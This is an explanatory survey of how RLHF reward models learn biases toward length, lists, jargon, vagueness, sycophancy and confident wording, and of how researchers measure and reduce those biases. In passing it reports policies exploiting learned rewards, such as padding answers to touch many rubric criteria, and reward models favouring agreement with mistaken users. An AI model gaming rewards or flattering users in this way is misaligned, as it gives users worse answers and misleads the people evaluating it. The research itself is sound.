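# How reward models acquire preference biases and how training amplifies them

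## What is a reward model, and what counts as a bias in it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers use it because people can recognise a helpful answer far more easily than they can write a formula for one. Instead of a formula, RLHF uses a second model, the reward model, which learns from people's comparisons between responses and can then give a numerical score to any response, including ones nobody has read. Training then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

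A reward model's score only approximates the judgements the model was trained on. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) report in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that earlier researchers found reward models to favour length, formatting, invented content and flattery of the user, among other things. A language model trained to maximise such scores can learn to produce more of all of these. For this reason, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, treat a reward model as a target for optimisation and not as an accurate picture of human values.

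### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF usually starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. For any prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible response, and researchers call this distribution a policy. The base policy is the policy before optimisation against the reward model.

Developers first sample two or more responses to each of many prompts. A rater, who may be a person or another language model, then marks which of two responses is better. The chosen and rejected responses to the same prompt form a preference pair. Raters can also rank larger sets. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for which raters ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs.

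Developers then build the reward model, usually by adding a small layer to a language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number. Developers train the whole network so that chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones, and they commonly stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

In the last step, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can then repeat the process by collecting new feedback on the updated policy and using it to refine the reward model, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes.

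### What the reward model learns from a preference pair

Most reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score r, and that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends on the two scores in this way:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ, called the logistic function, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

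loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | Predicted probability of the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

A score difference of 1 therefore predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. Differences add up, so if A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, the model predicts that raters will prefer A to C 88% of the time. The loss falls steeply while the reward model ranks a pair in the wrong order and flattens once it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, so the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or scores closely have the most influence on fitting.

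A predicted 73% preference for response A could mean that each rater wavers between A and B, or that 73 raters in 100 firmly prefer A while the other 27 firmly prefer B. A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot distinguish these cases.

The preference loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 5 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. The added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The developers of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models after pretraining, ran one reward model, from the company Skywork, over several public preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, chosen responses averaged −4.23 and rejected ones −8.41. In Arena Human Preference, the averages were 17.06 and 12.08.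 Rejected responses in the second dataset therefore scored far above chosen responses in the first, on average, and the developers warn against ranking the datasets on that basis. Their training run nonetheless used a length penalty that lowered the score of an over-long response only when the raw score was positive, so the penalty's effect depends on a zero point that the preference loss does not determine.

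The label on a preference pair also leaves out the rater's reason. Suppose that when exactly one response in a pair contains a list, that response wins 60% of the time. A reward model that could detect only lists would fit these data by scoring responses with lists log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. The raters may like lists, or they may have ignored formatting and chosen the more complete answer, which more often contained a list. The labels are the same either way. A real reward model detects much more than lists, and it can separate the two explanations if the data include enough complete answers in prose and enough thin answers in lists. If those examples are scarce, minimising the loss does little to separate them. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that preference judgements merge many considerations into one verdict and so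 hide what the resulting reward will favour.

### Optimising against the score

A policy that chased the score without limit could drift towards strange responses unlike anything the raters compared. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from the base policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write it, for each prompt, as:

maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

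Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the base policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are. It is the average, over responses that π produces, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under π than under π₀. A response that has become ten times as probable contributes log 10, or about 2.3, so at β = 1 its reward must be about 2.3 points higher to offset the KL penalty. At β = 10, 0.23 points are enough, so β is the optimisation strength. Notation varies, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) multiplies the KL term by β, so a larger β there means weaker optimisation.

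The formula is an idealisation, and developers sometimes drop the penalty. The *Rufus-Air* team set it to zero for most of their coding stage. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), researchers trained an NVIDIA model without the penalty. However, neither run used a learned preference score as its reward, and drift is most worrying with learned scores.

Best-of-N uses a reward model without training the policy. For each prompt, the developer samples N responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N means stronger optimisation, because the selected response tends to have a higher reward. Developers can also train on the selected responses, as Gaebler and colleagues did when they fine-tuned their models on the top-scoring candidate for each prompt.

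Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same logistic form as the Bradley–Terry loss, but it replaces each response's score with 1/β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the base policy. The policy in effect acts as its own reward model, so it can learn a pattern in the labels just as easily. In practice, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas a reward model can score whatever the policy is writing now. The *Rufus-Air* team gave this as their reason for choosing reinforcement learning.

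### Attributes and biases

Saying that a reward model "prefers" lists is shorthand for a statement about how it scores texts that contain them. To make such statements exact, Wang and colleagues define an attribute as a description in words of some feature of a text, together with a yes-or-no test for whether a text has it. For example, "contains a bulleted list" and "ends with an offer of further help" are both attributes. The test can be a simple pattern search or a question put to a language model.

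A reward model prefers an attribute if, on average, a response scores higher with the attribute than without it. Wang and colleagues estimate this from counterfactual pairs, two versions of one response that differ as nearly as possible only in the attribute. They call the preference a bias if Claude Sonnet 4.5, a capable language model that stands in for human judgement, picks the version with the attribute less than half the time. A slightly wider usage also counts preferences for attributes to which people or the judge are indifferent. That seems sensible, since a reward model that gives higher scores for something nobody wants will still push a policy towards it.

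On either version, a bias is relative to a standard and to a set of prompts. The list of biases may change with the judge, and the prompts matter as much. Wang and colleagues tested Skywork-V2-8B, then the top-ranked model on a leading benchmark for reward models, and found no preference for lists on 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets. On 64 prompts asking how to do everyday tasks, they found a strong preference for them. Because the definition concerns an average, it also excludes isolated mistakes. A single response that earns an undeserved score is an error, and it is evidence of a bias only if other responses with the same describable feature also earn extra reward.

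### When is a preference for lists a bias?

Someone who asks how to change a bicycle tyre has good reason to want numbered steps. If raters choose the numbered version, and would defend that choice on reflection, a reward model that scores lists higher on such prompts has learned what it was supposed to. The preference that Wang and colleagues found on how-to prompts may well be of this kind. We can't tell from the difference in reward, because it would look the same if the preference were a mistake.

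Raters can also favour lists for reasons they would not endorse. A person comparing hundreds of pairs of responses may take a tidy layout as a sign of careful thought, yet agree if asked that bullet points should not decide between two explanations of why a war began. A reward model that learns this habit predicts its raters' choices accurately but is still biased by the standard they would endorse. Language models used as raters have similar habits. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 strongly favoured every formatting pattern in the study, and that the formatting preferences of an open reward model, FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, matched the patterns in its training data.

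The remaining possibility is that only the reward model has the preference. The raters in the 60% example might have had no interest in lists, and the reward model could still have learned to reward them. *From Lists to Emojis* includes a result that suggests this can happen but doesn't prove it. After other researchers fine-tuned FsfairX on data meant to remove several biases, none of them related to formatting, its preference for lists became stronger. They hadn't intended to reward lists more, though the new data may have accidentally included more lists among the preferred responses.

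A reward model learns from a limited sample of its raters' preferences, so it can reward a feature that accompanies good answers but doesn't make them good. Shapira and colleagues describe any systematic tilt in a learned reward as "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution", but that description fits only a model that has recovered its raters' preferences exactly.

These cases call for different checks. New labels from the same raters, on pairs that differ only in formatting, would expose a preference that only the reward model has, but not one it shares with the raters. Detecting a shared preference requires an outside standard, which could come from asking raters to reflect, writing down what the model should do, or using an independent judge. A judge with GPT-4's preference for formatting would be a poor choice. Gaebler and colleagues similarly distinguish what judges happen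 to prefer from what a developer intends a model to optimise.

### Learned scores, judges and rubrics in 2026

Developers now use other sources of reward alongside the Bradley–Terry reward model. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, they generally use the program. Elsewhere, many use a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes evaluations of responses, or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Shan and Shao describe the usual rubric reward as a weighted sum of the scores for each criterion, which often come from a language-model judge.

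Recent technical reports describe various combinations of reward methods. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA ran RLHF as a separate stage after training on checkable tasks, to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. For the smaller *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a generative reward model on data that included human preferences, citing evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and are harder to exploit. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a generative reward model to compare each response with a fixed reference answer, and includes a penalty to limit length. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, learned outcome scores and generative reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs furthest from the classic design. On tasks that are hard to check, it replaces scalar reward models with rubrics and a generative reward model, and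 the policy itself does the grading.

Some training pipelines still use learned scores. The *Rufus-Air* pipeline scores instruction-following with rubrics, web search with a language-model judge, and the quality of open-ended answers with a Bradley–Terry model from the Skywork series that Wang and colleagues examined. Its developers put the open-ended stage last because they consider a learned reward especially easy for a policy to exploit.

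Even explicitly worded rubrics can introduce their own biases. When the *Rufus-Air* team added criteria for desirable but optional content, about ten criteria per prompt, the policy began to write long, repetitive answers that touched on as many of them as possible. Its answers grew shorter when the criteria covered only required content.

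## How can a bias in a reward model be measured?

To test whether a reward model favours long answers, one can score a few thousand responses and compare the average reward of the long ones with that of the short ones. When the responses are sampled from the base policy, the difference between these averages is called the reward gap. It is easy to compute, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because longer answers also tend to be more complete.

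Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for a complete answer and nothing for length. If 80% of long answers are complete and only 30% of short ones are, long answers will score 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1 point higher on average. A developer who mistook this difference for a length bias might penalise length and so discourage complete answers. Collecting more responses wouldn't correct the mistake, since it would only make the estimate of 1 point more precise.

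Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, used GPT-4 as a judge to compare its ordinary responses with altered ones. Responses written to be detailed won more often than ordinary responses, and concise ones won less often. But when the researchers pasted the same response three times, which tripled its length and added no information, it lost to the single copy more often than it won. This shows that a judge can favour longer answers on average without rewarding every way of making an answer longer. It doesn't prove that length has no effect, because repetition is itself a fault.

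### Counterfactual pairs and bias strength

A fairer test uses counterfactual pairs, which compare a response only with another version of itself. Wang and colleagues define the bias strength of a reward model R towards an attribute as the average difference in reward over many such pairs:

bias strength = average of [R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)]

Here x is a prompt, y₁ is the version of the response with the attribute, and y₀ is the version without it. In the example above, lengthening a complete answer without adding anything would leave it just as complete. The bias strength for length would therefore be 0, even though the reward gap is 1.

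Bias strength is measured in reward points, and a point means different things in different models. The reward model FsfairX gives some film reviews scores between −5 and −8, while another, ArmoRM, gives many chat responses scores near 0.1. To compare models, *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) divides the average difference in reward by a measure of how widely the rewards vary. For a judge that only picks a winner, Wang and colleagues measure bias as the share of pairs in which the version with the attribute wins, counting a tie as half a win.

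The result also depends on which responses the researchers start from. Adding jargon to plain answers may change the reward by a different amount than removing jargon from technical ones, if only because technical answers often respond to technical questions. Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately and find that they can differ substantially.

### Why rewrite a response twice?

Ready-made counterfactual pairs are rare, so researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite existing responses. This is cheap. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each. But the rewriter often changes more than the attribute being tested. GPT-4o corrected typos even when told to change nothing else. If a researcher compares the original with the rewrite, any reward for the corrected spelling looks like an effect of the attribute.

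Reber and colleagues' method, RATE, deals with this by rewriting twice. The first rewrite reverses the attribute and the second restores it. The researchers then compare the two rewrites with each other and leave the original out. For a response y that starts with the attribute, the two estimates are:

single rewrite: R(y) − R(y with the attribute removed)

double rewrite: R(y with the attribute removed and then restored) − R(y with the attribute removed)

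For a response that starts without the attribute, the rewriter adds it first and then removes it.

To test the method, the researchers needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They chose "starts with a vowel", which should hardly matter to a reward model, and added typing errors only to the film reviews that started with a vowel. FsfairX gave these scores to two of the reviews:

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
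|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typing errors | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added errors | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Average of the two | | | | −1.0 | −0.05 |

Comparing the two originals directly would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.4 points. The single-rewrite estimate is still badly wrong, because the first rewrite of the top review corrected the spelling as well as changing the opening word. Both rewrites of that review have correct spelling, so the difference between their scores is 0. Across the whole dataset, the direct comparison and the single rewrite gave increasingly negative estimates as the researchers added more errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to 0.

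The errors cancel on average if the rewriter's unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the reward does not depend on whether the attribute is present. Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is unbiased under these assumptions and some technical conditions.

One of the paper's examples shows how the first assumption can fail. Asked to make a positive response about a criminal justice degree negative, GPT-4o turned a list of what the degree could provide into a list of what it could not. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the positive version. The double-rewrite estimate is therefore 0.070, but the two rewrites differ in their claims as well as their tone. Rewriting twice removes changes that both rewrites share, such as corrected spelling, but not changes that appear and disappear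 with the attribute.

Reber and colleagues also applied both methods to several leading reward models and found that comparing existing responses gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. They suggest that much of the reported "length bias" may come from how researchers measured it. However, even a small preference for length is a bias if people prefer the shorter version, and only human judgements on the same pairs can show whether they do.

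### Five attributes compared with human judgements

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected such judgements for five attributes:

- length, meaning extra words;
- structure, such as lists;
- jargon, meaning unnecessary technical language;
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user;
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones.

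The researchers used 100 queries per attribute. For length, structure and jargon, the queries came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models. For sycophancy, they generated queries that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they combined 78 human-written questions about language-processing research with 22 generated ones. GPT-4o wrote the responses and rewrote each one twice, following RATE.

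Three people judged every pair, and the majority decided which version people preferred. The researchers then gave the same pairs to four reward models, all trained on a preference dataset from Skywork, and to three language models acting as judges. They report two measures:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the attribute. The same share for the human majority is the human skew.
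- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority prefer different versions.

A model can match the human skew and still be badly miscalibrated. If people and a model each prefer the sycophantic version in half the pairs, but never in the same pairs, both skews are 50% and miscalibration is 100%.

The table gives the results for the reward models, averaged over all four:

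| Attribute | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Below the human skew | About 50% | 40.6% |

The reward models' strongest preference was for structure, which was also the preference that people most clearly shared. Measuring skew alone would have made it look like the worst bias of the five. Length is closer to the usual idea of a bias, since the reward models leaned towards the longer version and people towards the shorter one.

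Jargon is harder to classify. The reward models chose the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, so they may not have a bias towards jargon in the sense of giving it a higher reward on average. But people chose that version in only 20.9% of pairs. If the two sets of choices were unrelated, they would disagree in about 49% of pairs. They actually disagreed in over 50%, so the reward models' choices did not help predict which version people would prefer.

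The language models acting as judges had different weaknesses. They disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. They also preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%. A researcher who used one of these models in place of human judgement could therefore overlook sycophancy in a reward model.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly each attribute correlated with being preferred. Across the five attributes, the correlation averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. On average, people mildly disfavoured these attributes, while reward models moderately favoured them. Both figures come from the same pairs and judgements as the skews, so they aren't additional evidence.

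In 2,500 preference pairs from the Skywork data, when only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. A reward model could have learned to prefer structure and jargon from these imbalances.

The training data favour jargon, however, while the new raters preferred it in only 20.9% of the counterfactual pairs. In ordinary responses, jargon may accompany expertise that raters value, but the counterfactual rewrites add jargon without adding expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest instead that people notice an attribute more when it is the main difference between two responses. The two groups of raters may also have had different tastes. The reward models' skew of 47.5% is much closer to the figure in the training data, which fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

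### What did fine-tuning on counterfactual examples change?

If reward models learn these preferences from imbalances in the data, additional examples might correct them. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the attribute and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They paired the rewritten response, still labeled as rejected, with the original chosen response. They made between 500 and 1,000 pairs for each attribute and fine-tuned the reward models on them. For structure and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

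Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average distance between the models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The averages hide large differences between attributes. The table gives changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
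|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The results for vagueness and jargon clearly improved. For length, the models chose the longer version less often, but there is little sign that they agreed with people more.

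Miscalibration rose for structure and sycophancy. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection: the reward models' preference for structure already roughly matched people's, and their preference for sycophancy was weaker than people's, so training against either attribute moved the models further from human preferences. Both intervals include 0, so the increases could be due to chance, but the explanation is plausible because the new examples penalised the attribute whether or not people preferred it.

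The researchers also trained models on length, jargon and vagueness together. Skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to just over 23% for jargon, and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. Any other correction method could overcorrect in the same way if developers don't first measure what people prefer.

### How can researchers check a rewrite?

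All of these measurements depend on the quality of the rewritten pairs. One basic check is whether the rewriter added the attribute at all. Wang and colleagues used a language model to check this for the 17 attributes that their automated search had proposed. For 16 of them, at least 91% of the rewritten responses had the attribute. The exception, using long, multi-sentence bullets in ideas for TikTok videos, was present in only 77%. A failed rewrite usually makes the measured effect smaller, because the two versions differ less than they should.

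Researchers also need to know whether anything besides the attribute changed. Wang and colleagues told their rewriters to leave even mistakes in place, then had a language model grade each pair from 1 to 10 on how little else had changed. Most pairs received 9 or 10. In a separate test, a language model that was shown pairs but not told the attribute usually guessed it correctly. These checks matter especially for this study because it relied on single rewrites, which are open to the error that RATE is designed to remove. Most of the original responses lacked the attribute, so the researchers saved money by using the originals as the versions without it.

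Removing an attribute cleanly seems to be harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of rewrite on 50 response pairs. When they simply told a language model to make the change, one language-model judge gave additions an average score of 9.38 out of 10 and removals 7.97. A second judge gave 9.44 and 8.43. The researchers then discarded unsuitable cases and showed the rewriter which passages to edit, which raised the first judge's average for removals to 9.32.

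A rewrite can receive a high grade and still change more than the attribute being tested. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the attribute is answering directly before giving context. The original response confusingly says that cattle have "wings or the ability to fly" but are not naturally capable of flight. The rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03. This made the response more direct, but it also added a clear and correct answer that the original had lacked. When the rewriter took a response that was already correct and moved the answer to the end, the reward fell by only 1.3. Testing both directions doesn't separate the effect of directness from that of correctness, but a large difference between the results is a reason to read the original and rewritten responses.

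Agreement between rewriters is further evidence. Wang and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to rewrite the same responses, and found that their rewrites of a given response tended to change the reward by similar amounts. A quirk of one rewriter is therefore unlikely to explain a result that all three produce, but a habit they share, such as tidying up punctuation, could.

A control edit can help show whether a model is responding to the attribute being tested or to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) studied language models that answer questions, not reward models. Changing a patient's gender in medical questions altered one model's answers 14.9% of the time, but paraphrasing a single sentence altered them almost as often, 14.1% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes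 a similar share of the text.

This criticism applies less to bias strength, which is an average, than to counts of changed answers. If paraphrasing raises some rewards and lowers others at random, the changes cancel in the average, but every changed answer still adds to the count. The changes don't cancel if rewriting tends to shift rewards in one direction, as it did when GPT-4o corrected typing errors. A matched paraphrase would reveal such a shift.

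### What remains uncertain after these checks?

Some attributes can't be changed without changing others. A vaguer answer gives less information, and an answer with less jargon may be less precise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee they have completely separated one attribute from the others, and Reber and colleagues note that judging the quality of a counterfactual is ultimately subjective.

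Some of the apparent preference for vagueness that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in reward models may be a preference for layout. In the example pair they publish, the specific response is in continuous prose, while the vague one is a series of short points under labelled headings. The reward models also strongly preferred structured responses. One example can't show how common this difference in layout was, but comparing vague and specific responses with the same layout would test whether it contributed to the result.

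The human percentages are also imprecise because they come from small samples. After the researchers excluded ties and three-way splits, 85 to 98 pairs remained for each attribute. For length, the human skew of 33.7% is based on 89 pairs and has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show that people tended to prefer the shorter version, but not to detect a small change after fine-tuning. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 950 pairs.

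Raters also often disagreed about individual pairs. The study reports agreement of 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, but a two-to-one vote counts as 67%, so all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Raters choosing at random between the two versions would all agree 25% of the time, or less often if they sometimes chose a tie. Another three raters might well have reversed many of the majority verdicts for these two attributes, so some of the measured miscalibration probably comes from unreliable verdicts rather than reward model errors. The human skew is more dependable because it averages over all the pairs.

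Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the three raters for that attribute were study authors. They had the technical knowledge to judge the answers, but they also knew which attribute they were studying. Independent experts would provide a stronger test of vagueness, where fine-tuning appeared to help most.

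## Which biases do leading reward models show?

*Skill-RM* (June 2026) compared reward models on three general benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average, 85.6%, among the models that output a single score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested this model and four others for biases involving length, expressed uncertainty, answer position, agreement with the user and the writing styles of particular language models. Every model tested showed all five kinds of bias, though the size and even the direction varied.

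The benchmark leader is called Skywork-Llama-8B below. Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B come from the same training pipeline but start from different language models, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. AllenAI-Llama-8B comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth model, DeBERTa, dates from 2023 and scores far lower on benchmarks. It is named after the language model it is built on.

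Most of the tests use questions with known answers, such as school maths problems and multiple-choice exams. Fein and colleagues could therefore check whether a superficial feature led a reward model to score a wrong answer above a right one. Scoring the wrong answer higher is a mistake whether or not people like the feature, so these tests need no human judgements about style.

### Length can lower a score as well as raise it

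For the length test, a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved maths problems many times. The researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words. They then had the same model expand the correct solution, to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one:

| Reward model | Correct solution at original length | Correct solution after expansion |
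|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long. It did well on the expanded solutions only because the correct solution was now the longer one. The four newer models show the opposite pattern.

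Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to overcorrection, because the newer models' developers curated their training data to remove a preference for verbosity. This is plausible, but the audit compares finished models, so it can't isolate the effect of the curation. The expansion may also have introduced errors, which a reward model should penalise. Some penalty for padding is reasonable too, since the raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study usually preferred the shorter version. But the penalty becomes a problem when it outweighs correctness, as it did for AllenAI-Llama-8B in many of the pairs.

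The newer models don't penalize longer responses on every benchmark. On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark, they tended to give longer responses higher rewards (rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47), though those responses may also have had better content.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) tested reward models on public comparisons in which people had chosen the shorter, plainer answer. A Skywork-V2 model with 1.7 billion parameters agreed with people in only 22.9% of these pairs, and four other reward models agreed in 20.3% to 50.7%. Selecting pairs this way exaggerates the problem. If 60% of people would prefer the more elaborate answer in some pair, a reward model that scores that answer higher has predicted the majority correctly, but it fails the test whenever the person who voted came from the other 40%.

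Overcorrecting for length bias can also make a reward model less accurate when people want a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues with two remedies for length bias. One balanced the lengths in the training data, and the other separated length from quality inside the reward model. Both weakened the correlation between reward and length, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

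### Uncertainty costs more than being wrong

To test expressed uncertainty, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the four possible responses like this:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

A small penalty for hedging a correct answer is acceptable, but the actual penalties were much larger. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drops ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

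When both answers were wrong, the models usually also preferred the direct one. Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the hedged version in 0.7% of maths pairs and in at most 10.0% of pairs from each of the other datasets. The one clear exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which preferred hedged wrong answers in 62.6% of pairs from PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong options. All of these results come from tests of a single hedging phrase, and the models might penalise a more specific statement of doubt less.

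A second test attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer. Ideally, a reward model would favour the "high" label on questions where it can identify the right answer and a lower label where it can't. The rank correlation between the preferred label and the model's success was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, the highest of the five, and almost 0 for DeBERTa.

### Where the right answer appears in the question

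Language models that judge two responses side by side can favour one because of its position. The reward models in this audit score one response at a time, so Fein and colleagues instead tested whether accuracy changed when they moved the right answer among the options listed in the user's question.

The position of the right answer affected the reward models' accuracy, especially in maths. When the question listed the options in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on the maths questions differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the right answer came first or last, compared with at most 3.1 points on the other three datasets. DeBERTa's gap on the maths questions was 37.2 points. DeBERTa tended to favour the last option, whereas the four newer models tended to favour the first over the last.

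### Agreement with a mistaken user

The researchers next added the user's own suggestion to the question, in the form "I think the answer is X." They kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, so that deferring to a mistaken user could not count as sensible uncertainty. The table shows how often each reward model then favoured the user's answer:

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
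|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. AllenAI-Llama-8B nearly always supported users who were right, but more than half the time it also supported users who were wrong. DeBERTa supported right and wrong users at almost the same rate, so its agreement was almost no evidence that a user was right.

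This is a narrow form of sycophancy, since the suggestions concern facts and the test doesn't cover flattery or agreement with opinions. Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs did concern opinions, and there reward models chose the more sycophantic version less often than people did. The two studies don't conflict, because they used different reward models and different questions.

### Rewards for a familiar writing style

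Reward models learn partly from text that other language models wrote, so they might come to favour one model's style. To check for this bias, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses to real users' prompts and calculated how probable each response was under ten language models. A response counted as typical of one model if it was more probable under that model than it generally was under the other nine. The researchers then correlated this measure with the reward.

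For each reward model, the ten correlations had an average size between 0.08 and 0.12. Some were larger, and all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The researchers roughly estimate that style accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4–16% for the language models with the strongest effects.

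Fein and colleagues treat these correlations as contamination of the reward. The evidence is weaker than for the other biases because the study did not control for answer quality. For example, Skywork-Llama-8B gave lower scores to text typical of two Llama 2 models, but those models are old, and text that resembles theirs may be worse. Rewriting the same answers in different models' styles would be a fairer test.

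### Removing a bias by removing a direction

A reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, called its activations. The last layer typically multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to produce the reward. If a feature such as hedging shifts the activations in roughly the same direction for every response, researchers should be able to remove that shift without retraining the model.

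Fein and colleagues estimate the direction from contrasting examples. They average the activations h of responses with the feature, subtract the average for responses without it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then correct every response's activations:

corrected h = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the activations extend along p, and α sets how much of that component to remove. At α = 1 the formula removes all of it. To remove several directions at once, the researchers make them perpendicular to each other, then subtract the component along each.

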